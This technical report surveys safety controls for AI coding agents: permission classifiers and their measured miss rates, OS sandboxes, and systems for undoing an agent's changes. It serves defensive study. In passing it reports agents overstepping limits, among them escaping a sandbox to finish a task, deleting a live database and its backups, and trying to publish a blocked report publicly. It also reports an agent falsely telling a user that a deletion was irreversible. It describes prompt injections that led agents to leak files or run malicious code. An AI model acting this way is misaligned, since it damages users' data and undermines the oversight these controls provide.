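The classifier decides in up to two steps. In the first, the model answers only yes or no, under an instruction to block when in doubt. Most actions pass this step and run at once. If the first answer is to block, the model rereads the same material, reasons step by step, and makes the final decision.

This saves computation because the slow reasoning runs only on the few actions that the first stage flags. The second stage can release those actions but can't block any that the first stage let through, so it removes false alarms but also lets through some actions that the first stage rightly flagged.

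### Scripts the agent wrote and scripts it found

Anthropic's instruction to judge the contents of a script the agent wrote also covers indirect code. For example, if a Python script assembles a shell command from pieces, the classifier should work out the finished command.

The classifier can do this because the tool call that wrote the file, with the full text, is still in the record when the agent asks to run the script. This may fail in a long session. Anthropic says each check sends only part of the conversation, so an early write might be missing. If the agent has edited the script several times, the classifier also has to piece together the current version from those edits.

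The classifier never receives the contents of a script that was in the project before the session, such as one that came with a recently downloaded repository. The agent may read every line of the script, but the text comes back as a tool result, which is not passed to the classifier. The classifier has only the script's name, the arguments and whatever the user said about it. Wu and colleagues describe two tasks in which auto mode allowed a command that the user had requested, although a tool already in the project also did hidden damage.

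### What happens after a block

When the classifier blocks a command, the agent receives the refusal as the result of its tool call, along with an instruction to look for a safer route and not to work around the block. In one case inside Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. The classifier stopped it, and the user decided what to do next.

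After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user. In March, Anthropic wrote that an automated run with nobody to ask would end at this point. According to Anthropic's current documentation, the blocked action doesn't run but the agent keeps working.

Repeated refusals don't stop an agent, so one left running overnight can keep trying new versions of a dangerous command. If each version had an independent 17% chance of getting through, at least one of three would get through 43% of the time. The true figure is probably much lower, because the same classifier will tend to treat similar commands alike.

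If the server that reviews an action returns no verdict, Claude Code blocks the action, so a failed check only delays the work.

### Error rates in March 2026

Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions before release. The first was 10,000 real tool calls by its own employees, used to measure false blocks. The second was 52 real overeager actions that employees had refused or someone had flagged afterwards. The third was 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data, many of them disguised.

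| | False blocks, real calls | Misses, overeager actions | Misses, artificial leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The 17% is about nine of the 52 actions. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30% (95% confidence interval). The set also leaves out any dangerous action that nobody noticed, and the classifier may do better or worse on those.

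Suppose a team's agents make 10,000 tool calls a week, and 20 of them are dangerous in the same way as the 52. The second number is a guess, because nobody has published a reliable one. The expected weekly counts are then:

| | Harmless calls blocked | Dangerous calls blocked | Dangerous calls allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 848 | 18.7 | 1.3 |
| Both stages | 40 | 16.6 | 3.4 |

The second stage spares the team about 800 false alarms a week but lets through about two more dangerous actions. Because the 17% miss rate is uncertain, the estimate of 3.4 missed dangerous actions a week could range from about two to six. Around 70% of the remaining blocks would still be false alarms. If only two calls in 10,000 were dangerous, one would get through about every three weeks, and more than 95% of the blocks would be false alarms.

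The number of blocks is a poor measure of how much harm the classifier prevents. Anthropic says about 10% of sessions at one customer, the payroll company Gusto, included a block, and calls this evidence that the classifier is useful. But if the classifier wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless calls, a session of 26 harmless calls has a 10% chance of at least one block.

### Why most misses concerned consent

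In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly detected the danger, such as a deletion or a force-push (which overwrites the history of a shared branch), but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. In one case, a user wrote "clean up the PR" (pull request), and the classifier treated this as permission for a force-push that the message never mentioned. In other cases, it treated the user's earlier approval of something similar as permission.

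This may also explain why the classifier missed far fewer of the artificial leaks. Few requests could be mistaken for permission to send passwords to a stranger's server, so the classifier can block that command based on its danger alone, whereas deleting an old branch is acceptable if the user wants it gone.

Anthropic wrote that it had tried to fix the problem by rewording the classifier's instructions but had found no change that did more good than harm. The current documentation requires the user's message to name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous, such as the branch that a force-push would overwrite, so "You can force-push" is not enough. An approval normally covers one action. The August post gives no new miss rate for the 52 actions, so the effect of the stricter wording is unclear.

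If the user forbids an action, for example by writing "don't push", the classifier should block it even if it would otherwise allow it. But this instruction, too, can be lost in a long session, so Anthropic recommends a deny rule for any restriction that must always apply.

### Later tests by Anthropic

Apollo Research, an AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. It gave Anthropic a set of attacks that had worked, and Anthropic changed the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the project, such as whether the repository was public. Apollo then tested the new version on both that set and a second set that Anthropic had not been given. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

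The second set is the better evidence, because Anthropic could have fitted the classifier to the first. If the old miss rate on the second set was also 12%, the new rate would be half of that plus 2% of the other 88%, or just under 8%. So the improvement seems to carry over to new attacks of the same kind. The results are weak evidence about honest mistakes, because Apollo designed its attacks to get past the classifier.

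Anthropic also studied real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged and whose users had agreed to data use. A model graded how much harm each session had caused and whether the user had explicitly asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

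The comparison has a selection problem because both percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on how readily the safety systems flag sessions in each mode. Suppose each mode has 100,000 sessions, 63 of them harmful, and the systems flag all the harmful ones. If they flag 1,000 manual sessions in total, the harmful share is 6.3%. If they flag 2,625 auto mode sessions in total, the share is 2.4%, even though auto mode has prevented no harm. Users also chose their own mode, and the two groups may have done different work. The result is consistent with auto mode being safer than manual approval, but doesn't establish it.

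### A test with ambiguous requests

Independent evidence is much less favorable. In April, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested auto mode on 128 requests that left room for misunderstanding. The requests covered four kinds of administrative work: deleting old Git branches, cancelling jobs on a cluster, restarting services and deleting stored files. Some named the exact target, while others were as vague as "my stale job for ticket 4812 could use attention". Fixed rules about ticket numbers, owners and environments determined which targets the agent was allowed to act on, and forbidden targets with similar names were placed alongside the permitted ones.

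Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out the tasks in containers with imitation command-line tools and attempted 253 actions that changed something. Of these, 142 affected a target that the request didn't cover. Auto mode allowed 115 of the 142, a miss rate of 81.0%.

That figure combines two different failures:

| Actions | Unsafe, blocked | Unsafe, allowed | Miss rate | Safe, blocked | Safe, allowed | False-block rate |
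|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by the classifier | 27 | 64 | 70.3% | 22 | 47 | 31.9% |
| File edits inside the project | 0 | 51 | 100% | 0 | 42 | 0% |
| All | 27 | 115 | 81.0% | 22 | 89 | 19.8% |

Auto mode approves edits inside the project automatically, without sending them to the classifier. When the agent couldn't find the command for cancelling a job or deleting an object, it often opened the file where the test environment kept its records and removed the entry, and all of these edits went through. This gap would do less harm in most real projects, where editing a local file doesn't cancel a job on a cluster. It could matter in projects that keep the settings of live systems as files.

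For scripts, the 70.3% figure is more relevant because launching a script normally goes to the classifier. It is still not comparable with Anthropic's 17%, as Ji and colleagues stress. Anthropic's 52 actions came from ordinary work, whereas these requests were designed to test the boundary of what the user had permitted. A classifier that recognises danger but misjudges consent should do badly on such requests, as this one did. Checking that a job belongs to the user requires looking at the list of jobs, which is a tool result.

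The classifier also seemed to react more to the size of an action than to its target. It missed 94.4% of unsafe actions when the request named a single target and 77.6% when it covered a wide range, though part of this difference comes from the mix of tasks. On high-impact targets such as live systems, it blocked more safe and unsafe actions alike, and its false-block rate rose from 9.2% to 34.8%.

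The gate made little difference overall. The agent safely completed 29.7% of the 128 tasks without it and 32.8% with it, a gain of four tasks. The researchers ran each request once, with one model, and used another model to judge which actions were unsafe. A human reviewer agreed with that model on 44 of 50 actions. Anthropic has since changed the classifier, and its current rules specifically cover commands that affect other users' jobs on a cluster, so repeating the test might well give a lower miss rate.

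### Codex Auto-review

OpenAI's Codex also has a model that can approve actions in the user's place, but it reviews far fewer of them. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, local commands run by default in a sandbox that typically limits them to the current project and blocks network access. A command needs approval only if it has to go beyond those limits. With Auto-review on, a separate agent decides on these requests, considering the user's intent, the security policy and the likely effect. OpenAI's *Auto-review* states that turning the feature on doesn't change the sandbox.

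Trębacz and colleagues describe a snapshot of use inside OpenAI in which 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed in the sandbox and ran without review. The other 720 would each have interrupted someone under manual approval. Auto-review approved 713 of them and refused seven. After four of the refusals, Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user.

If Codex runs `bash rebuild.sh` in its default sandbox and the script deletes the project's source code, Auto-review does not check the command. Claude Code's classifier would at least receive it. But the network block stops a Codex script from uploading a key, even if no model has recognised the danger.

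In OpenAI's own tests on artificial cases, Auto-review refused 90.3% of overeager actions and 99.3% of prompt injections that tried to run an attacker's code, steal secrets or upload data. The rate for prompt injections fell to 90.2% when the team added destructive deletions and data tampering, so this lower figure is more relevant to someone worried about deleted files. OpenAI says that most of the missed cases weren't serious enough to block, and that its researchers often agreed.

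Auto-review also approved 99.1% of the real requests that OpenAI's employees had approved by hand, so it rarely blocks what they would allow. The figure is weaker evidence that the approvals were right, since tired people approve nearly everything. Trębacz and colleagues add that their testers found ways to mislead Auto-review and that it shouldn't be treated as a guarantee.

In July 2026, the AI Now Institute reported that hostile text in a third-party code library could lead both Claude Code in auto mode and Codex with Auto-review to run malicious code. Neither vendor had answered a request for comment when ITPro published *The agents you use to beef up cybersecurity*. Trajectory Labs had tried a different set of attacks on Claude Code in auto mode, and all of them failed.

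### Current defaults

Auto mode began in March 2026 as an optional preview for teams, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. On 14 August it became the default for new sessions on most paid plans. From Claude Code version 2.1.283, interactive sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor start in auto mode on every plan, unless the user or an administrator has chosen otherwise. Sessions in organisations that have Anthropic's configuration for US health data start in manual mode.

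Since version 2.1.302 of Claude Code, runs started by a script or another program begin in manual mode. Nobody is there to answer an approval prompt, so Claude Code refuses any call that needs approval unless a rule or the calling program approves it. A project's own settings file can't turn on auto mode, so a downloaded repository can't enable it for the person who opens it.

In OpenAI's May 2026 documentation, the user was still the default reviewer of Codex's approval requests, and Auto-review was optional. Auto-review has no effect if the user has told Codex never to ask for approval, because Codex then makes no requests to review.

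In the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, Soldani (2026) warns that Claude Code's limits and features change weekly. He advises organisations to decide first which permission mode each group of users starts in and who may change it.

Claude Code users can sensibly let the classifier handle routine commands and add ask rules for the few that a person should review, such as a deployment to a live system. Prompts then stay rare enough for people to read. Anthropic still recommends personal review for high-stakes changes to live infrastructure. However, ask rules match the command as the agent wrote it, so a deployment inside a script won't trigger a prompt unless a rule also covers launching that script.

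## Confining the script while it runs

Command rules, scanners and permission classifiers have to predict what a script will do before it runs. With a sandbox, the operating system limits what the running process can do, whatever the script contains. This stops the script from deleting files outside the project, even when the delete command is inside a Makefile. But the script can still do any damage the limits allow.

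### How the operating system limits a process

Every program has to make system calls to the kernel, the core of the operating system, to reach files or the network. When a Python script tries to delete a file, for example, the kernel checks whether the process has permission, then either deletes the file or returns an error such as "Permission denied". `rm`, `find -delete` and compiled programs all make the same few system calls, so one limit enforced in the kernel covers the alternative commands that a deny list would have to name one by one.

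The limits also pass from a process to every process it starts. In the rebuild example, a limit on the shell that runs `rebuild.sh` also applies to `make`, the compiler and any helper script that came with a library. Claude Code's sandbox relies on this inheritance. With the Linux mechanisms that agents use, a process can add restrictions to itself but not remove them, so hostile code can't simply switch the sandbox off from inside.

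Programs outside the sandbox keep the user's full rights. Anthropic says that in Claude Code these include the built-in file tools, hooks (commands that the harness runs at set moments) and MCP servers (plug-ins that give the agent extra tools). A sandboxed script may be able to get such a program to do something the script can't, so some sandboxes also restrict messages between processes.

### The main mechanisms

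| Mechanism | System | What it restricts | Agents that use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landlock | Linux | Files and folders by path and, in newer versions, TCP ports and some messages between processes | Codex, Cursor |
| seccomp | Linux | Types of system call | Codex, to cut off the network |
| Bubblewrap | Linux | Which folders the process can find, and which of them it can write to | Claude Code, Copilot, Codex |
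| Seatbelt | macOS | Files and network, through a list of rules | Claude Code, Codex |
| Separate accounts, restricted tokens and firewall rules | Windows | Files by account, and network access | Codex |
| Container | Mostly Linux | Everything outside a packaged set of files | Gemini CLI |
| Virtual machine | All | Everything outside a simulated computer | Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work |

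The Linux entries come mainly from Zhong and colleagues' comparison of harnesses, and they change between versions of a harness. In November 2025, *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis* (Willison, 2025) listed Landlock and seccomp for Codex. By May 2026, *Codex CLI Sandbox Internals* (Vaughan, 2026) described a version that also used Bubblewrap. The user chooses one policy, and Codex translates it into the controls the operating system offers.

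Landlock and seccomp complement each other. A seccomp filter receives the type of system call and a few numbers. It can block all network connections, but it can't distinguish `build` from the home directory because it receives a file path only as a memory address. Landlock checks the actual file or folder, so it can distinguish them. Bubblewrap gives the process its own view of the disk. A typical set-up makes the whole disk read-only except for the project folder.

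Windows has no close equivalent, and OpenAI rejected every existing option it considered before building its own sandbox. According to InfoQ (2026), the first version created an artificial identity with write access only to chosen folders, and needed no administrator rights. The later version needs administrator rights during setup. It runs commands under separate local accounts, so Windows applies its normal rules between users, and a firewall controls network access.

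Containers and virtual machines isolate more but take longer to start. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) lists approximate start-up times of 30 milliseconds for Bubblewrap, 100 for Firecracker (a small virtual machine) and 300 for Docker containers that run without administrator rights. Starting a new Docker container for each of 300 commands would add a minute and a half, though a harness can avoid most of that by keeping one container open for the whole session. The stronger isolation matters when the code is hostile. Programs in a container or a process sandbox normally share the user's kernel, so a flaw in the kernel can let them escape, whereas a virtual machine has its own kernel.

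Whoever sets up the sandbox then has to choose a policy, which comes down to four decisions.

### Writable folders

The strict setting allows writes only to the project and a temporary folder. A script with a wrong path then can't damage other work, and no script can add a command to the shell's start-up file to run later. But some ordinary tools fail under this setting. Package managers, for example, often write to shared folders elsewhere.

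A looser setting also allows writes to these folders or to a whole working area. In a configuration that OpenAI published for its own use of Codex, everything under `~/development` is writable. This avoids interrupting developers when a job spans several projects, but a faulty script in one project can damage all the others.

Part of the project may need protection too. The `.git` folder holds the project's history and can hold hooks that Git runs automatically, so a script that can write there can destroy the history or add a hook that runs code later. The first Windows sandbox for Codex protected this folder. But `git commit` also writes there, so the agent can't commit its work without an exception.

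Claude Cowork offers a setting between read-only and full access, in which Claude can change files but not delete them. This prevents the most obvious accidents, but emptying a file can do as much harm as deleting it.

### Readable folders

The loose setting allows reads almost everywhere, as Claude Code's sandbox does by default, because reading changes nothing on the disk and programs need libraries, configuration files and other files from many places. Few jobs fail under this setting, but every script can read SSH keys, cloud credentials and private documents.

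Users can put the folders that hold secrets on a deny list, but the script can still read a key stored elsewhere. The strict setting blocks the home directory and allows only the project and the system folders that programs need. Someone then has to find out which files each tool requires, usually by running it and reading the errors.

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains that file and network limits depend on each other. A script that can read a key can send it off the machine unless its network access is limited. Without file limits, a script can escape the sandbox and regain network access, for example by changing a program that later runs outside the sandbox.

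### Network destinations

The strictest setting, and Codex's default for local work, blocks all network access. This stops a script from uploading data or downloading hostile code. But many jobs need a package or a documentation page from the internet. According to OpenAI, Codex's cloud version installs packages during a setup phase with network access, and the agent then works offline unless the user allows access.

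On a local machine, the usual compromise is a list of allowed domains. Claude Code's sandbox lets the script reach the network only through a local channel to a proxy that runs outside the sandbox, so a script that doesn't use the proxy can't connect. The proxy checks each requested domain against the list and prompts the user about new ones.

A list of allowed domains limits where a script can send data, but not what it can do there. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an example from Claude Cowork, which needs access to Anthropic's own servers. A hostile file in the user's folder led Claude to upload other files to an attacker's account on those servers. The company concluded that allowing a domain means allowing every function available there. It now uses a second proxy that rejects requests carrying an access key other than the user's.

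Wang and Zheng's sandbox, Sandlock, can also restrict requests by type and by path within a site. A policy could allow downloads from a package registry but block uploads, although a script can still hide a little data in the address of a download. The proxy can read encrypted traffic only if the sandboxed program trusts a special certificate. Otherwise, it can check only the destination.

### Credentials

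The safest arrangement keeps the real credential outside the sandbox and lets a trusted program use it on the script's behalf, because a script can't leak a credential it never had. In the web version of Claude Code, Git inside the sandbox holds only a limited substitute credential. A proxy outside the sandbox checks Git's request, including the target branch of any push, and then adds the real credential.

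Keeping the user's keys from the script takes work for every service, and some tools need to read a key file themselves. Giving the script the user's own key is simpler and makes everything work, but it exposes whatever that key unlocks. A short-lived token with narrow rights is a reasonable compromise, because the user can cancel it without replacing their own credentials. File rules also don't cover environment variables, which often hold access keys. A new process inherits these variables from the harness, so the harness has to remove any that contain keys before it starts the script.

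Keeping keys out of the script's reach matters most when the model doesn't refuse a malicious instruction. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic employee pasted in a malicious prompt that a colleague had sent as a test, and Claude sent cloud credentials to an outside address in 24 of 25 runs. Because the instruction came from the user, there was nothing unusual for a scanner of incoming text to detect, or for a classifier that compares actions with the user's request. Blocking access to the folder that held the credentials, or to any host not on an approved list, would have stopped the transfer.

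### Three scripts under one policy

Suppose the rebuild project is in `~/work/shop` and the sandbox has this policy:

| Choice | Setting |
|---|---|
| Write | `~/work/shop` except its `.git` folder, and one temporary folder |
| Read | The same folders, `.git`, and the system folders that hold programs and libraries |
| Network | Only through a proxy that allows one package registry |
| Credentials | None in readable files or environment variables |
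| Blocked commands | No rerun outside the sandbox |

A script might try to delete the home directory with `rm -rf "$HOME"`, as in the Codex incidents. `rm` first has to list the directory's contents, which the policy doesn't allow, so the kernel returns an error before anything is deleted. If the policy allowed reads everywhere, `rm` could work its way through the home directory. The kernel would reject every deletion outside the project, but `rm` would empty the project itself, because it is writable and inside the home directory. The same can happen if Bubblewrap hides the rest of the home directory but leaves the project in its usual place.

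A confined script can still delete the project's source code. Suppose it runs `make clean`, and the Makefile contains `rm -rf src .git`. The policy allows writes to `src`, so `rm` deletes it. The deletion of `.git` fails, so the user can restore the last committed version. Any changes to `src` since that commit are lost unless the harness took a snapshot.

If a script tries to send an SSH key to an unlisted host, the kernel blocks it from reading the key. If someone had left a copy in the project folder, the script could read that copy, but the proxy would reject the destination. The key could still leave by other routes. The script could print it, the harness would add the output to the prompt, and an agent under an attacker's influence could pass it on through an MCP server, which runs outside the sandbox. The script could also save the key in a source file that the user later publishes.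 Both routes require the script to read the key first, so blocking access to the key protects more than the list of hosts does.

### Sandlock

Most of these policies are fixed before the script starts. That works for folder access, but some decisions depend on what happens during the run. For example, installing packages requires the network, while running the tests afterwards usually doesn't.

Sandlock uses Landlock and seccomp to enforce every rule that it can settle in advance, such as which folders are writable. For the rest, the kernel pauses the system call and passes it to a supervisor, a small program outside the sandbox. When a script tries to connect to a named host, the supervisor copies the destination, checks the copy, and makes the connection itself. This prevents the script from swapping in another address after the check, which is the same kind of attack as changing a script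 between approval and launch. If Sandlock can't enforce a rule reliably, it blocks the action.

A harness can also tighten the limits during a run, for example by cutting off the network as soon as the test program starts. Wang and Zheng warn against using a program's name as the barrier, because hostile code can rename a program. The supervisor uses the name only to decide when to add a stricter limit.

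Different stages of a job can have different limits. One stage might read private data without network access, then pass its result to a second stage that has network access but can't open the data. A hijacked first stage can still put a secret into the result, so the protection depends on how well the user divides the job.

Wang and Zheng measured these costs on a laptop-class processor:

| Test | Without a sandbox | Sandlock | Docker |
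|---|---|---|---|
| Running one trivial command | About 1 ms | About 6 ms | About 44 times Sandlock's time |
| Database writes per second | 75,500 | 75,200 | About 76% of the unconfined rate |
| Small network exchange that the supervisor handles | 20 µs | 55 µs | 19 µs |

The extra 35 microseconds would matter to a program that exchanges thousands of tiny messages, but not to an agent that waits a second or more for a model to respond. `make`, Python, Node and a common test program ran unmodified once they had access to their temporary folders.

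There is less evidence on how well Sandlock protects the machine. It passed all ten of the researchers' own checks, which included blocking a read outside the permitted folders and a connection to an unlisted host. These checks show that the rules work as written, but they don't rule out an attacker getting around them. The researchers exclude kernel flaws from their claims and recommend a small virtual machine for hostile code on shared servers. Sandlock needs Linux 6.12 or later.

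### ActPlane

A rule that limits which folders an agent can access can't express "run the tests before committing", because each action is fine by itself and only the order matters. In *ActPlane*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) built a system that enforces such ordering rules in the Linux kernel, across all the processes an agent starts.

ActPlane labels processes, files and connections, and passes the labels on. A process that reads a `.env` file receives a label, as does any file it then writes and any process that reads that file. A rule can block every labelled process from the network, however many scripts lie between the secret and the connection. ActPlane also records whether the tests succeeded after the latest change to the code, so that it can enforce the order of events. A rule can block an action, stop the process or only send the agent a message.

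The researchers collected 1,361 instructions to agents from the `CLAUDE.md` and `AGENTS.md` files of 64 popular projects to find out how many rules such a system could enforce.

| What a check would need | Share of instructions |
|---|---|
| One action, such as a command or a file access | 29% |
| The order of several actions, or the path data took | 16% |
| The contents of a file | 38% |
| A judgement about reasoning or style | 17% |

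ActPlane covers the first two rows, or 45%. Many of these instructions don't name the exact command or folder, so an agent first has to read the project and translate them into rules. The agent can add stricter rules later, but it can't remove or weaken those loaded before it starts.

In the main test, agents replayed 190 recorded pieces of coding work, 114 of which broke a rule. ActPlane detected 77.2% of the violations. Three checks that examined only the agent's tool calls detected 34% to 40% of them, and almost none of those hidden inside an ordinary-looking file. The main weakness was the agent's translation of the rules. Some translations were too narrow to catch the violation, and others blocked permitted work.

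The wording of the refusal mattered as much as detection. When ActPlane's refusal included the rule that applied and what to do instead, the agent complied after 97.7% of detected violations, compared with 31.4% when it received a bare error. Ordinary sandboxes return bare errors, so a harness can probably improve compliance a lot by naming the blocked path and the permitted alternative in the error message. But harmless work was also wrongly disrupted more often with explanations, in 18 of 76 cases compared with one for bare errors, perhaps because agents also followed explanations when the rule was too broad.

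A second test used 361 office and system tasks from a safety benchmark. Without ActPlane, the agent did something unsafe in 106 of them, and ActPlane prevented 78 of these (74%). It also intervened in 16% of the tasks that had been safe without it. The result probably overstates how well the method works, because the benchmark's instructions call for the unsafe action and a model wrote the rules after reading those instructions. If a prompt injection arrived halfway through a task, the model would have written the rules without seeing it.

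With 32 rules loaded, ActPlane slowed a replay of an agent's tool calls by 1.9% and the compilation of the Linux kernel by 6.5%. With 100 rules, the slowdown stayed below 8.4%. These slowdowns are small, but loading ActPlane requires administrator rights, which Sandlock doesn't need.

### Fewer prompts, and the current defaults

Sandboxes also reduce the number of approval prompts, since a command that can't reach outside the project needs less review. In October 2025, Anthropic reported that its sandbox had cut permission prompts by 84% in internal use. Anthropic was measuring its own product and gave no details of how it counted, and the figure doesn't show whether the sandbox reduced harm. Fewer prompts could still improve safety if people read each one more carefully.

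Codex has three modes, according to OpenAI. In "read-only" mode, it needs approval to edit files or run commands. "Workspace-write", the default for local work, lets it edit the project and run routine commands inside the sandbox. "Danger-full-access" removes the file and network limits.

Claude Code's sandbox is off until the user turns it on. If it then can't start, for example because Bubblewrap isn't installed, Claude Code by default runs commands without it, as Anthropic stated in July 2026. Setting `sandbox.failIfUnavailable` to `true` makes Claude Code exit instead. Anyone who depends on the sandbox should change this setting, then check that a harmless attempt to write outside the project fails.

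### When the sandbox blocks legitimate work

Some of the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected describe sandboxes that blocked test suites, project builds and access to the graphics processor. When a command fails in the sandbox, many harnesses offer to run it again without the sandbox. The command then has all the user's rights, and the only remaining check is an approval prompt or a permission classifier.

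Rerunning a failed command outside the sandbox removes the protection where it is most useful. A command usually fails in the sandbox because it tried to reach something outside. The cause could be a package manager trying to read its cache or a hostile library trying to read keys, and the error may look much the same in both cases. A rerun can also repeat work the script finished before the block, such as adding a line to a file. It is safer to find out which folder or host the command needs, add it to the sandbox policy, and rerun the command inside the sandbox.

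According to Zhong and colleagues, repeated offers of this kind have led users to turn the sandbox off altogether. The users in the Codex `$HOME` incidents were running Codex without a sandbox. Organisations can prevent this. OpenAI's published configuration permits only the two sandboxed modes, and administrators of Claude Code can require the sandbox for every developer and forbid reruns outside it.

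Agents also look for ways around a sandbox. Anthropic reports that Claude models have escaped from one to finish a task, with no attacker involved. In Claude Code, a process outside the sandbox decides whether the limits apply to each command, so a persuasive injection or a careless click can let a command run without them. The first version of Claude Cowork ran the whole agent inside a virtual machine, and nothing outside could exempt a command from its limits. But Cowork was unusable whenever the virtual machine failed to start, so Anthropic moved the agent's loop outside and kept only code execution inside. The isolation also prevented companies' security software from monitoring what happened in the virtual machine.

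Established parts of these systems have been more reliable than new ones. Anthropic found that the virtual machine software and seccomp were dependable, but its own proxy failed. In 2026, researchers reported flaws in the sandboxes and harnesses of several products, including those described in ITPro's *Flaws in some of the most popular AI coding tools left developers*. Vendors fixed most of the flaws.

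### Harm inside the permitted area

Even a flawless sandbox protects only what is outside it, and the project folder inside may be the most valuable one on a programmer's computer. Zhong and colleagues found reports of agents that deleted writable project files, overwrote credential files in the project or discarded uncommitted work, all within the limits set for them.

A narrower policy helps when the task is predictable. A script that only compiles the program could be given write access only to `build`, so it couldn't change the source code. But an agent that fixes a bug has to change source files, and a folder rule can't separate a good change from a bad one in the same file.

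## Running first, then keeping or undoing the effects

A sandbox that confines a script to the project folder can't stop it from ruining the project. One way to address this is to run the command in an environment where its changes can be undone, then let the user review them and decide whether to keep them. Nobody has to predict what `make clean` will delete, because the user can see what it deleted and restore the files.

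In *GoEX*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made an early case for this approach, which they call "post-facto validation". They argue that people often find it easier to judge the outcome of an action than to read the code beforehand. They compare this to tasting a cake instead of checking the recipe, but concede that checking the process may be better for an audit report.

Their system, also called GoEX, carries out actions a model proposes and undoes them on request. To undo changes to files, GoEX can either run a reverse command written by a model, after trying it on a copy of the folder, or restore a version of the files it saved beforehand. Restoring a saved version is more dependable, because to reverse a command like `make clean`, a model would have to recreate whatever the Makefile deleted. For actions that can't be undone, such as sending an email, GoEX limits the possible damage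 by giving the model only the credentials the task needs.

### What each kind of copy can restore

Programmers already have several ways to return to an earlier state. The first three rows of the table draw on a comparison by Zhong and colleagues.

| Method | What it can restore | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Git | Committed versions of the files it tracks | Uncommitted work, files outside the repository, and files the user told Git to ignore |
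| Filesystem snapshots, as in ZFS and Btrfs | Everything in a chosen folder or disk at the time of the snapshot | Going back can also discard the user's own recent work, and the disk must use one of these formats |
| Overlay filesystem, which writes changes to a separate layer | The original files beneath the layer | One layer mixes the changes of many commands, and adding a layer per command slows file access |
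| Separate backup | Whatever it includes, even after the disk fails | Work since the last backup |

Git normally stores a project's history inside the project folder, where a script can delete it, as the cleanup script did in the incident with the Windows junctions. TechRadar quotes the developer admitting that he was "not properly using GitHub", the site where many programmers keep a second copy of their repositories. Pushing to such a site before a session is an easy safeguard, provided the agent has no credentials that let it delete the copy.

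An agent can delete backups in the same way if it has access to them. Jacobs, in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, describes an incident at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. In April 2026, an agent in Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the company's live database with one request to its cloud provider. The request also deleted the backups stored on the same volume. The company still had a three-month-old backup, but had to reconstruct later bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

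Many harnesses also have their own undo function, but it may not cover changes made by scripts. Claude Code's rewind feature restores files that Claude changed with the built-in editing tools. According to Anthropic, it does not track changes made by shell commands, so it can't restore a folder that `rebuild.sh` deleted. According to *Safe to Resume?* (2026), Cline, another coding agent, also saves a checkpoint after terminal commands. Such checkpoints generally leave out installed software, running services and files outside the project.

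They also leave out the memory of running programs. *DeltaBox* (2026) explains that restoring only the files makes them inconsistent with any program still running. A test server, for example, might keep using settings from a file that no longer exists.

An undo function also helps only if the user knows it works. In July 2025, an agent from the coding platform Replit deleted a database belonging to Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr. According to IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?* (2026), checkpoints eventually reversed the deletion, but the agent had wrongly told Lemkin that this was impossible.

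### YoloFS

Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a filesystem layer for undoing an agent's changes one command at a time on an ordinary Linux disk. All of the agent's shell commands reach the user's files through this layer.

When a command changes a file, YoloFS stages the change by saving the new version separately and leaving the original unchanged. Later commands find the new version at the usual path. At the end of the session, the user reviews the combined changes and either commits them to the real files or discards them. The agent can't commit its own changes.

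YoloFS also takes a snapshot after each command and gives the agent a list of the files the command created, changed or deleted. If something looks wrong, the agent can return to an earlier snapshot. YoloFS keeps the abandoned changes on record, so the user can still find out what went wrong.

Undoing changes doesn't help once a script has read a secret. YoloFS therefore pauses a command that tries to use a path with an "ask" rule, and asks the user about that path. By default, the home directory has an "ask" rule. If a malicious library tries to read the user's SSH key during `cargo build`, YoloFS asks about the key file, which is much easier for the user to answer than a question about `cargo build`. If the user doesn't answer in time, YoloFS denies the access.

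The slowdown is small. In the researchers' tests, reading and writing a large file was within 2% of the ordinary filesystem's speed. Committing more than 100,000 files at the end of a work session on the Linux kernel took 3.5 seconds.

#### Hidden side effects

The researchers tested YoloFS on 11 small projects in which a routine command also did hidden damage. A "formatter", for example, deleted documentation. Depending on the project, the harmful code was in a readable script, a Makefile, a longer chain of scripts or a compiled program. They ran Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6, with and without YoloFS, and did not warn the agent about possible damage.

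Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in 10 of the 11 tasks. With it, the agent noticed the damage and restored an earlier snapshot in eight tasks. In the other three, it accepted the changes because they seemed to fit the task. One deployment script copied the source code to a new folder and then deleted the original. The agent noted the deletion but treated it as a normal part of deployment.

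Zhong and colleagues count all 11 as prevented harm, because the damage was still staged and the user could have rejected it. But the test didn't measure whether people would reject it. Someone who reviews a whole session at once may well miss one deleted folder, especially when the agent has described the deletion as normal. The projects had only 10 to 41 lines of code each, which made unexpected changes easier to notice.

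#### Routine tasks

A second test had 112 simple file tasks, such as copying or deleting a file, some of them outside the project. An automatic driver approved every request and chose "don't ask again" where it could.

| Harness | Tasks completed | Questions to the user per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 99% | 0.4 |
| Claude Code | 98% | 0.9 |
| Codex | 100% | 0.4 |
| Copilot | 96% | 1.3 |
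| Gemini CLI | 75% | 2.2 |

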